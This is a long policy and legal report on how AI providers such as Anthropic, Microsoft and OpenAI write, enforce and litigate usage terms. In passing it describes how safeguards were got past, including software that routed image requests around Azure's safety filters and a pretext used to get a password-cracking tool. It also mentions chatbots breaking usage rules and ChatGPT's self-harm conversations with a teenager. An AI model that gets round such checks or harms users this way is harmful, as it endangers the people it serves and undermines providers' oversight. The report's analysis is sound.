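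If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem and prevent it from recurring, but severe or recurring abuse can lead to suspension without that chance. The company could point out that its users write fiction and close the account of the person who attempted the jailbreaks. If the company ignored the email, Microsoft could suspend or terminate its access.

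### Warnings, limits and bans

Anthropic lists a similar range of sanctions. It may warn customers, or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. These sanctions also apply to customers who reach Claude through a cloud host. Anthropic can impose any of them if it suspects that a customer has violated the policy, whereas Microsoft says it confirms abuse first.

Like the consumer terms that Pandit and colleagues studied, the policy does not tie particular sanctions to particular violations, and Anthropic does not commit to starting with the mildest. Some discretion is necessary, since a warning would make little sense for someone designing a nerve agent. But a business that makes an honest mistake about a vague rule can't tell whether it will receive a warning or lose its access.

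Suspending a customer is also a crude response when only one of its users has broken the rules. If one of the bank's 200,000 account holders misused the assistant, suspending the bank would take the assistant away from the other 199,999. Anthropic could warn the bank instead, and the bank could block that person.

Some violations have consequences beyond the contract. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities, and made 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. About 84% of them came from hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images.

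### Verified access for security and life-science work

Filters can rarely distinguish a professional's request from a criminal's, so Anthropic lets eligible users apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program.

Verification changes what the filters allow, but it doesn't replace the usage policy. A verified security tester still needs a bank's permission before looking for weaknesses in its network. The policy is less clear on biology, because it has no exemption for research like the one for authorised security testing. It prohibits modifying biological agents to "adjust or optimize" their lethality. Read literally, this covers a laboratory that weakens a virus to make a vaccine, although the section's heading concerns weapons. A laboratory with verified access would be wise to have Anthropic confirm in writing that the access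 covers its project.

Microsoft's approach depends more on the customer's relationship with the company. Every customer can adjust how severe content must be before a filter acts. But Microsoft says only customers managed by one of its account teams or enrolled in an eligible programme can ask to switch the filters off partly or completely, and they must meet further requirements. A start-up that makes software for crime novelists may have as good a reason to switch them off as a large publisher, but be less likely to be able to apply.

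### What providers disclose

Anthropic publishes enforcement figures every six months. The table combines the latest, from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), with earlier ones going back to its *Platform Security* (2025). The appeal figures for late 2025 are those quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to AI accounts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as share of appeals |
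|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. This could be due to more abuse, better detection or a purge of fake accounts. The totals combine serious misuse with other violations, such as opening an account in a country that Anthropic does not serve. They also don't separate businesses from consumers, so they don't show how many API customers lost access.

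The share of successful appeals tripled in the same period, which suggests that Anthropic either banned more people by mistake or reviewed appeals more generously. This share can't be read as the error rate for all bans, because Anthropic received only about 35 appeals for every 1,000 bans in early 2026. People running fake accounts have little reason to appeal, and some people with a good case probably give up.

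Anthropic also publishes threat reports about malicious actors and the attack patterns it has identified. These reports can show what serious misuse looks like, but not how much goes undetected. Its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act cover enforcement and complaints for certain features of Claude.ai, its consumer app, but not the API.

Other companies are not necessarily more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of transparency. The average was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while a middle group that included Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged 36. The subjects on which companies disclosed least included how people use the models after release and what effects that use has.

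Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter that year, so companies did not necessarily become more secretive across the board. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. For the 2024 edition, several companies had clarified how they enforce their usage policies. Outsiders can read those policies in full but have much less information about how often customers break them.

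### Independent tests of compliance

Researchers have tried to fill this gap by testing products themselves. In *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues examined 782 custom GPTs, chatbots that users build on OpenAI's models by adding instructions, files or connections to other software. OpenAI reviews each one before listing it in its GPT Store.

The researchers tested chatbots for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, three areas where OpenAI's rules prohibited specific behaviour. Their software wrote prompts to suit each chatbot's description, sent them and had a language model judge the replies. The prompts were direct requests, not jailbreaks. Measured against human labels, the automated judge had an F1 score of 0.975, where 1 means no missed violations and no false alarms.

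They found that 58.7% of the chatbots, or about 459, gave at least one reply that broke the rules. This test is demanding because a chatbot that broke a rule in 10% of its replies, independently each time, would have a 57% chance of failing at least once in eight prompts. The result does not mean that most replies broke the rules, and it does not give a rate for the whole store because the sample covered only three areas.

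Most of the violations came from OpenAI's own models, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed most of them without any customisation. Customisation tended only to make them worse. OpenAI could therefore prevent many violations by changing its models, whereas removing one chatbot leaves the models' behaviour unchanged. OpenAI's review had also missed some obvious cases. A search of the store for "girlfriend" turned up chatbots designed for romantic companionship, which its rules prohibited. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026), the study led to the removal of some offending chatbots.

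Shen, Shen and colleagues found a much lower figure in a much larger survey. They built a tool that collected 755,297 custom GPTs over eight months, then used AI scoring and human review to identify 2,051 misused ones across ten forbidden scenarios, or about one in 370. The two findings are compatible, because a homework helper that writes a student's essay on request would fail the first study's test but might not count as misused in the second. The larger study also recorded only 28,464 conversation flows, so it may have missed chatbots whose descriptions looked harmless.

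*Machine Learning in the Wild* (2026) examined 45 open-source software projects in areas that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. The researchers compared each project's use of AI models with the models' terms and found potential violations in 25 projects, about 56%. Typically, a project automated a task the model was not intended for, or used the model in a restricted field such as healthcare or finance. The projects did not explicitly build in human review, but the researchers accept that people using the software could provide it. All the potential violations involved proprietary models, mostly because the open-weight models seldom came with terms of use.

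None of the three studies tested private business systems such as the supermarket chain's hiring tool, which outsiders cannot access. The best evidence about compliance therefore comes from public products, which are also the easiest for a provider to check.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled services used by an Israeli military unit after journalists reported what the unit was storing. Israel's Ministry of Defense was buying cloud storage and AI services, including translation, from Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) had said in May that its acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct bound the ministry like any other customer. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the company also said that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

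On August 6, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure since 2022. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts the investigation, which The Guardian carried out with the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit turned to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure to hold an entire population's calls. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

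Microsoft announced a review on August 15 and hired the law firm Covington & Burling. They studied Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails, but did not open the ministry's files because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They found evidence that supported parts of the report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

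On September 25, 50 days after the article, Microsoft's president announced the decision to staff. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Sources quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* said Microsoft had told Israeli officials that the unit had violated the company's terms of service.

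The sanction may have had little effect on the surveillance. Israeli news outlets quoted military officials saying that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost no operational capability. Sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft disabled only specified services and continued to provide others to the ministry, including help with cybersecurity.

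Microsoft headquarters also investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes, as cited by The Decoder. The subsidiary's head has since left. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises better checks before the company signs national security contracts, periodic policy reviews as circumstances change, and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously. These measures could reveal similar uses earlier without anyone reading customers' files.

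Berger argues that companies have a responsibility to refuse illegitimate surveillance, because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies. But he warns that agencies may stop relying on foreign companies that can cut them off, and recommends that companies publish clear policies in advance. Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance, but the company did not know enough about what this customer was doing to apply the rule.

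### Use that providers cannot see

Some AI customers can also arrange for less scrutiny. Microsoft lets eligible customers apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which removes human review, though Microsoft may still notify them of suspected abuse. A law firm, for example, might apply because it doesn't want Microsoft's employees to read its clients' confidential information. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate as a result.

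This option, like permission to switch off filters, is open only to customers with an account team or in an eligible programme. Microsoft's staff may therefore read a small start-up's flagged prompts but not those of a multinational, which could do more damage. Microsoft may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. For previews of new AI features, it reserves the right to store customers' data to monitor for abuse.

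A model provider may see even less when a customer buys through a cloud host. Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) states that model providers, including OpenAI, have no access to models running in a customer's part of Azure. If a customer broke OpenAI's usage policy there, OpenAI would depend on Microsoft to notice. Data sharing of the kind Google requires for Anthropic's Covered Models reduces a provider's dependence on the host.

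Once a customer has downloaded an open-weight model, neither company necessarily sees any traffic. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the sanctions in the terms of five model families. Meta can terminate the licence for Llama 4, for example, while the terms for Google's Gemma, DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion provide for restrictions on use. But a copy on the customer's own computer keeps working after the licence ends, so the developer may have to go to court to stop its use.

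### Appeals

A customer who thinks a suspension was a mistake usually has to appeal to the company that imposed it. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. The Safeguards team, which also designs and runs the detection systems, can then investigate. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline. Banned users on its consumer plans can still export their data.

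There are few enough appeals for a person to review each one. At five minutes each, the 398,000 appeals from early 2026 would occupy about 32 full-time employees. The campaign No AI Lockout demands a real review, a real reason and a way back for people who lose their accounts. It argues that a public post can sometimes make a platform reconsider a suspension, and that ordinary users otherwise have only a form. This complaint about the procedure seems fair, although the campaign cannot show how many failed appeals deserved to succeed.

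Microsoft typically gives customers a chance to respond before suspending them, but an automatic block can come before that chance. On Microsoft's support forum, Le (2026) described losing the ability to deploy any model after a single run, apparently while using free start-up credits. He was still locked out after deleting his deployments and waiting several days, and he did not want to pay for technical support. A Microsoft moderator later explained that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked his account's Azure OpenAI resource.

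Microsoft treated Israel's Ministry of Defense very differently. It discussed the suspension with the ministry's representatives and gave them a chance to show that their use complied with the terms. There are good reasons to take particular care before disabling a military's systems, but a start-up may depend just as heavily on its only AI supplier.

A business that relies on a model can try to negotiate a better procedure before it signs. The hiring firm could ask for a named contact, a written reason for any suspension and a decision on any appeal within two working days. It would also need evidence to win an appeal, such as the log of the recruiter's reviews if Anthropic suspected nobody was checking the rejections.

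## Whether courts would enforce the terms

A provider can suspend a customer without going to court, but it needs a court to collect damages from someone who broke its terms or to stop someone who no longer depends on its service. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that such lawsuits would often fail. When they wrote, they knew of no model provider that had gone beyond suspending accounts and sued for damages or an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something).

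They argue that software companies can usually enforce licence terms through copyright, but AI companies probably own no copyright in their models' outputs or in the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. That leaves AI companies with contract law, which binds only people who accepted the terms, and federal copyright law may displace some contract claims. Laws against hacking and against breaking digital locks don't solve this problem, because they protect access to a system and have little to do with how people use it afterwards. Clauses that forbid competition are the least likely to be enforced, because they also raise antitrust problems.

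Most of these problems matter less when the customer needs an account. Henderson and Lemley accept that a provider may refuse access to its own service and cut off a user at any time. Their argument is much stronger when someone has already downloaded a model or copied its outputs.

### What a provider owns

Developers can enforce an ordinary software licence through copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, so a developer can permit copying on condition that users follow its rules, and sue those who don't. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court accepted that the terms of an open-source licence could be conditions of this kind.

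A model's outputs probably have no copyright protection in the United States. In March 2023, the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and the words, so the Office would not register the poem. A user who reworked it heavily might own the result as a compilation. OpenAI would own nothing, and its terms assign any rights it might have in outputs to the user.

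Whether copyright protects a model's weights is less certain. Henderson and Lemley give two reasons to doubt it. An automated training process sets the numbers, so nobody writes them, and the numbers are functional, while US copyright does not protect a procedure or a method of operation. A developer could compare weights to compiled programs, which courts protect even though they are also long strings of numbers that few people can read. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas no human-written version of the weights ever existed. This is a good answer, but it extends the Copyright Office's reasoning about AI-generated works to something the Office had not ruled on.

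A developer might instead claim that its weights contain training data whose copyright it owns. This would be unwise, because authors and publishers use the same argument to claim that the models are illegal copies of their work.

Developers do own the software that runs a model. This helps them little once the weights are public, since users can run the weights with other software. On a hosted service, though, every request must pass through the host's own code.

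### Who has accepted the terms

Most US courts hold visitors to a website's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice, for example through a conspicuous link. The bank's agreement is even easier to prove, because the bank clicked to accept Anthropic's terms when it opened its account.

Terms of service are harder to enforce against people who use a site without logging in. In January 2024, a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that had scraped Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could reach the public pages without logging in. People could also use ChatGPT without an account in October 2024, although its home page linked to the terms.

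Terms of service are harder to enforce against people who get a model's outputs from someone else than against users who agreed to the terms. Suppose a student asks a model 100,000 questions through her own account and posts the answers online, and a start-up downloads them to train a competing model. The start-up never promised the provider anything, so under the doctrine of privity the provider has no contract claim against it. If the provider held a copyright in the answers, that would bind the start-up even without an agreement. The provider might sue the student, but providers generally let users share outputs, so posting the answers may not have been a breach. Even if it was, she probably couldn't pay much in damages.

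### When copyright law displaces a contract

Contract claims arise under state law, and the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. It can do so even when copyright doesn't protect the material. Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and Henderson and Lemley argue that letting a website restrict that use by contract would defeat Congress's purpose.

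US courts disagree about when copyright law preempts contract terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that barred buyers of a database from using it commercially, reasoning that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. Many courts follow this approach, under which preemption would rarely stop a model provider from enforcing its terms.

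The federal appeals court in New York reached the opposite result in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It didn't own the lyrics, but it accused Google of breaching the site's terms by copying the transcriptions. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control copying. It ruled by summary order, a short ruling that does not set binding precedent.

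In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (May 2024), Judge William Alsup of a federal trial court in California applied a different form of preemption, which asks whether a state-law claim would frustrate the purposes of the Copyright Act. X had sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts that belonged to X's users. Alsup held that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system". But he distinguished X's take-it-or-leave-it terms, which applied to hundreds of millions of people, from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. On this reasoning, a provider would have a better case against a bank whose lawyers negotiated the contract than against a small firm that clicked to accept it.

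Enforceability also depends heavily on the clause. Courts usually ask whether a claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. A claim under a rule against copying text differs little from a copyright claim, but a rule against impersonating someone protects privacy and reputation. The table follows Henderson and Lemley's analysis, except that its last row applies their reasoning to Anthropic's rule on hiring.

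| Clause | What it controls | Chance of surviving preemption |
|---|---|---|
| No training of competing models on outputs | Copying and reuse of text | Poor, except in courts that follow *ProCD* |
| No infringement of other people's copyright | Copying | Poor |
| Non-commercial use only | Who may use the model | Good under *ProCD*; doubtful under *Genius* and *X Corp.* |
| No impersonation or malicious code | The purpose of the use | Fairly good |
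| Human review of hiring decisions | What the recruiter does | Good |

The terms that matter most for safety are therefore the least open to legal challenge. Anthropic's rule against tracking people without consent, which the location-search company would break, protects the people whose phones the police are tracing. Alsup wrote that copyright law should not displace state privacy laws, and Henderson and Lemley think courts should treat genuine safety terms similarly. They still expect disputes over vague terms and over any term that a provider uses to disguise a commercial restriction.

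### Distillation and competing models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In 2023, Stanford researchers used it to build Alpaca, training a small Llama model from Meta on an OpenAI model's answers. In 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all restricted using their services to build competing AI. Meta's Llama 2 licence had a similar rule, but Meta dropped it for Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and instead asked developers of derived models to begin the models' names with "Llama".

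A provider that sued over distillation would face most of these obstacles at once. It has no copyright in the outputs, which puts it in nearly the same position as the plaintiff in *Genius*. If it did claim copyright, the defendant could argue copyright misuse. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to let a software company enforce its copyright because its licence barred customers from building competing products for 99 years. Courts may also refuse to enforce a contract that harms competition.

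The provider would also be an unsympathetic plaintiff, because AI companies trained their models on other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, and defend this as fair use. Winning a distillation case could strengthen the contract claims of the websites the provider had scraped, while losing might help establish that such terms are unenforceable. Henderson and Lemley suggest that this helps explain why providers have not sued.

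AI providers still seem to be holding back from suing over violations of their terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, in violation of the company's terms of service and regional restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for 150,000. OpenAI had made similar accusations a week earlier in a memorandum to the US House Select Committee on China. Neither company appears to have sued.

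If Anthropic sued, it would have a stronger case over the fraudulent accounts than over the ban on training. Using a false identity to get past a regional block concerns access to the service, which a provider may control whether or not it owns the outputs. Anthropic would still have to bring a Chinese company before a US court and then collect any money awarded.

### The same clause in a Dutch court

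A Dutch court would approach a distillation clause differently, because preemption is an American doctrine. The leading European case, *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), began in the Netherlands. PR Aviation ran a price-comparison site using flight data taken from Ryanair's website. Ryanair required visitors to its site to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited automated extraction for commercial purposes.

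The Dutch Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether EU database law limited contract terms that restrict the use of a database. The Court of Justice held that it did not if the database had no protection under that law, and left the contract to national law. EU law gives lawful users of a protected database certain rights that no contract can remove, so a company may have more freedom to restrict the use of an unprotected database than a protected one.

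The EU also has a separate database right, which the United States lacks. It protects investment in collecting, checking or presenting existing data, but not in creating new data, so it probably would not cover text that a model generates. A provider in the Netherlands would still need to rely on its contract, but it would not have to overcome *Genius* or *X Corp.* The defendant could still invoke competition law or the rules on unfair terms. The start-up that found the student's answers online would not have agreed to the terms under Dutch law either.

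### Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen keys

A company can sue outsiders who break into its hosted service, as Microsoft did in federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group stole customers' API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying account, and sold access to OpenAI's image model on Azure. It also alleges that the group's software routed requests around Microsoft's safety measures and that users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

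The complaint named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It made seven claims, under laws on hacking, digital locks, trademarks, racketeering, interference with property and interference with contracts. None was for breach of Microsoft's terms. The last claim concerned Microsoft's contracts with the customers whose accounts the group had drained.

Microsoft also sued three unidentified users who had entered its systems but, as far as it could tell, had not made anything its terms prohibited. These three would not have violated a usage policy, so Microsoft's case against them depended entirely on how they got in.

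The hacking claim fits Henderson and Lemley's account of the law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access without authorisation, and in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that someone with lawful access does not break the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A thief with a stolen key has no lawful access. By contrast, a customer who persuades a model to write a password-cracking tool by pretending to teach a security class has probably broken the provider's terms, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone could call this hacking.

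Microsoft made a bolder claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It based the claim on its own Azure software, including its content-filtering code, to avoid the problem of who owns weights and outputs. It argued that the API keys controlled access to this software and that the group had also bypassed the filters. The argument about keys looks stronger because the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that getting around a model's guardrails is not circumvention under the DMCA.

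The Record reported that the court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website connected to the group. The defendants' location did not prevent this. When Microsoft explained why the case belonged in Virginia, it pointed out that the organisations that run the .org and .net domains are there. Microsoft said in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that it also wanted to deter others.

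A preliminary injunction does not decide who is right. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, the company's own list of such operations, mentions the seized domains but no damages or final judgment. Henderson and Lemley's 2024 statement therefore needs only a small correction. A cloud host has since won an injunction against people who misused a model, but did not ask the court to enforce its terms of use.

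### What a provider could recover

Even a provider with a valid contract claim may have little to gain from it. Damages for breach of contract normally put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Suppose the location-search company paid Anthropic $60,000 for an AI service that broke the tracking rule. If the company had kept its promise, it would have bought less, so Anthropic would have earned less. Anthropic might claim that the breach damaged its reputation, but it would struggle to put a figure on the damage.

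If the $60,000 was a year's fees, the liability cap would generally limit Anthropic's recovery to that amount, even if it proved a larger loss. The customer's uncapped indemnity is worth more to Anthropic. If one of the people the police tracked sued Anthropic and won $400,000, its loss would be a definite sum. Courts are also less likely to find a promise to pay preempted.

Statutory damages also avoid the problem of proving loss, because a statute sets the amount. Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 under the DMCA for each act of circumvention, as an alternative to proving its actual loss. It alleged at least 2,500 acts, which would total $500,000 to $6.25 million. No statute sets a similar sum for breaking a usage policy.

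An injunction may be more useful than damages when the misuse is continuing, but a party seeking one urgently has to show that it faces real harm. The law firm Proskauer describes a dispute between two legal technology companies in which the customer failed to show this. Fastcase had licensed its legal database to Alexi in 2021, then objected that Alexi was using it to power an AI research product. Fastcase ended the licence and sued for breach of contract, among other claims. Alexi asked the court for an emergency order restoring the earlier arrangement, warning that it would lose revenue and customers. The court refused because the harm was "too speculative".

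The hiring firm could face the same difficulty if a provider suspended it by mistake. It would need evidence of specific losses, such as a letter from the supermarket chain threatening to cancel its contract by Friday. By the time the letter arrived, the chain might already have found another supplier.

### Models that anyone can download

A provider of an open-weight model cannot close a user's account to enforce its terms, so it has to rely on its licence. If copyright does not protect the weights, withdrawing the licence takes away no right that the user needs. The provider may still have a contract claim against someone who clicked to accept the terms before downloading the model from its official page. But people often upload copies elsewhere with the licence changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies has made no agreement with the provider.

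In March 2023, copies of Meta's first Llama model appeared online. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted the copies, but recipients began to contest the notices, the model kept spreading, and Meta eventually gave up.

The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion prohibits using it to harass people. Many users have still made sexual images of real people with it, and Henderson and Lemley found no lawsuit by a model developer against any of them. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that misused open models in this way. He relied on California's unfair competition law, which applies whether or not the operators accepted a licence.

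Licences can still influence people who expect to obey them. A bank that runs an open-weight model will probably follow the licence to avoid a long dispute, even if its lawyers think they could win. Henderson and Lemley worry that this deters the wrong people. Llama 3.2's licence prohibited circumventing safety measures and made no exception for research, so it could deter a careful researcher from testing those measures while doing little to stop a criminal.

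### Terms as a defence

Providers have been more willing to cite their terms when someone sues them. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming among other things that OpenAI's models reproduced its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had obtained those copies with "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use".

OpenAI used a similar defence when the parents of Adam Raine sued it in a California state court. Raine, who was 16, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT that included discussion of self-harm. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, but none for breach of contract.

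In its November 2025 response, OpenAI said its terms required users to follow its usage policies, which prohibited using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", according to PC Gamer. It also cited the terms' limits on liability, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), he said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

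The terms could help OpenAI in two ways. They might limit what a user can claim under the contract, but this defense looks weak here because minors can generally cancel their contracts in California and the parents have a claim of their own for their son's death. The terms might also be used as evidence to support an argument that OpenAI warned against this use and that misuse caused the harm. But OpenAI also argued that the use was unforeseeable, and it evidently foresaw that someone might use its product for suicide, since it wrote a rule against it.

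As of March 2026, courts had yet to decide whether existing law makes AI companies liable when their chatbots inspire violence, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post by a University of Minnesota law journal. The post predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

A model provider could raise the same defence in a dispute over a business product. If the patient with the drug allergy sued the provider, the liability cap in the hospital's contract would not bind her, because she never accepted it. But the provider could still point to its instruction that customers evaluate outputs and argue that the doctor's failure to do so caused her injury, even though nobody had enforced that instruction before the accident.

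### Whether the rejected applicant could sue on the contract

The hiring firm promised Anthropic that a qualified person would review its rankings. Suppose nobody did, and an applicant lost her chance at a job. She is not a party to the contract, but US law sometimes lets a third-party beneficiary enforce a promise in a contract.

In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that an outsider who would benefit from a contract can sue on it only by showing, among other things, that helping her was a motivating purpose of the contract. An employee had sued the payroll company her employer hired, claiming that its mistakes had left her underpaid. The court decided that the employer had hired the company mainly for the employer's own benefit, so she could not sue on their contract.

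The applicant has a slightly better argument, because a rule that a person must review rejections seems meant at least partly for the people rejected. The firm would reply that it signed the contract to get access to Claude, and that Anthropic wrote the rule to protect itself. A court would probably agree with the firm. If the provider were OpenAI, the applicant would also have to overcome a clause stating that the agreement has no intended third-party beneficiaries.

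People and companies that aren't party to the terms usually rely on other branches of law. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in 2026 after a policyholder who had settled a disability claim asked ChatGPT for a second opinion on undoing the settlement. According to the National Law Review, the insurer's claims are interference with its contract, abuse of process and practising law without a licence, none of which depends on OpenAI's terms.

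The applicant would likewise do better to sue the employer for discrimination. Anthropic's policy might still help her as evidence. If the employer said it had no reason to think anyone needed to check the rankings, she could produce the contract in which its software supplier promised that someone would check them.

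## Laws that require, use or limit contract terms

A statute can bind people who never accepted a provider's terms. It can also add clauses that neither side asked for, or stop a company from relying on clauses it wrote. Legislators in California and the European Union have used these powers on AI contracts, and the US government has tried to make cloud hosts identify their customers.

### California's rules for licensees

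California's AI Transparency Act requires companies that make publicly accessible generative AI systems to embed a hidden marker, or "latent disclosure", in the images, video and audio those systems create. The marker identifies the company and the system and records when the content was made. The Act does not require markers in text, so a bank assistant that produces only text would not need them.

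A business that licenses such a system could remove the marker. The original Act, passed in 2024, tried to prevent this. Under the text in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, providers had to "require by contract" that licensees keep the system able to embed the marker. If a provider learned that a licensee had disabled this capability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. OpenAI has a similar term for its Prompt-to-Voice feature, but it can decide whether to act on a breach.

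California moved this rule's start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026, to match the EU's timetable, according to the National Law Review. On September 30 it enacted an amendment, SB 1000, that immediately ended the requirement, so providers had to include the contract term for only 59 days.

Under SB 1000, as published by CalMatters (2026), a provider only has to tell licensees about their legal obligations when it grants the licence. If the provider later learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it breaks the Act, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, or doesn't reply, the provider must report it to California's Attorney General.

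Suppose an app company strips the marker from a licensed image generator and the developer finds out at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The developer would have until 9 a.m. on Thursday to send its notice, and if it waited until then, the app company would have until 9 a.m. the following Monday to respond. The app could therefore produce unmarked images for a week after the discovery without either company missing its deadline.

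The change followed a dispute over open-source licences. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs together objected to mandatory revocation. They argued that developers can build on each other's work because open-source licences are permanent and irrevocable, and that notifying users would be enough. Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that GitHub had misdescribed these licences and that the AI systems in question were not free or open-source software anyway.

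Both sides are partly right about the licences. Apache 2.0 grants its copyright permission irrevocably, while the GPL ends a user's permission if they break its conditions, though those conditions don't include California's disclosure rules. Legislators settled the matter late, as an August draft described in The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* still required providers to terminate within 72 hours.

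The final version may work better against licensees than the one it replaced. The statute itself requires a licensee that receives a notice to stop using an unrepaired system. That duty applies even if the licence is irrevocable, and even if copyright doesn't protect the model's weights, as Henderson and Lemley suspect. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can seek $5,000 per violation. For providers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored a known breach for 30 days after its deadline could owe $150,000.

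SB 1000 is weakest on detection because it expressly does not require providers to monitor or investigate their licensees. A provider that does neither will rarely learn anything that starts the 72-hour period.

The amendment partly makes up for this by widening the definition of a provider. The Act used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users. It now covers systems of any size, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). An app company that produces its own version of a model may therefore have to comply as a provider itself. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that sites offering models for download also face duties from January 1, 2027.

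### Contracts with European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, prescribes clauses for contracts between financial companies and their technology suppliers. A bank in the EU therefore cannot simply click to accept a provider's standard terms. DORA covers digital services that suppliers provide continuously through computer systems, which probably includes access to a model through an API.

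Article 30 of DORA requires the full contract to be in one written document that both parties can download and keep. A bank that uses Claude on Google's platform accepts eleven documents, many of them web pages that the companies can edit, and this arrangement fits the requirement poorly. The contract must also specify where the supplier processes data and set minimum notice periods for termination. If a security incident affects the service, the supplier must help the bank, free or at a price agreed in advance.

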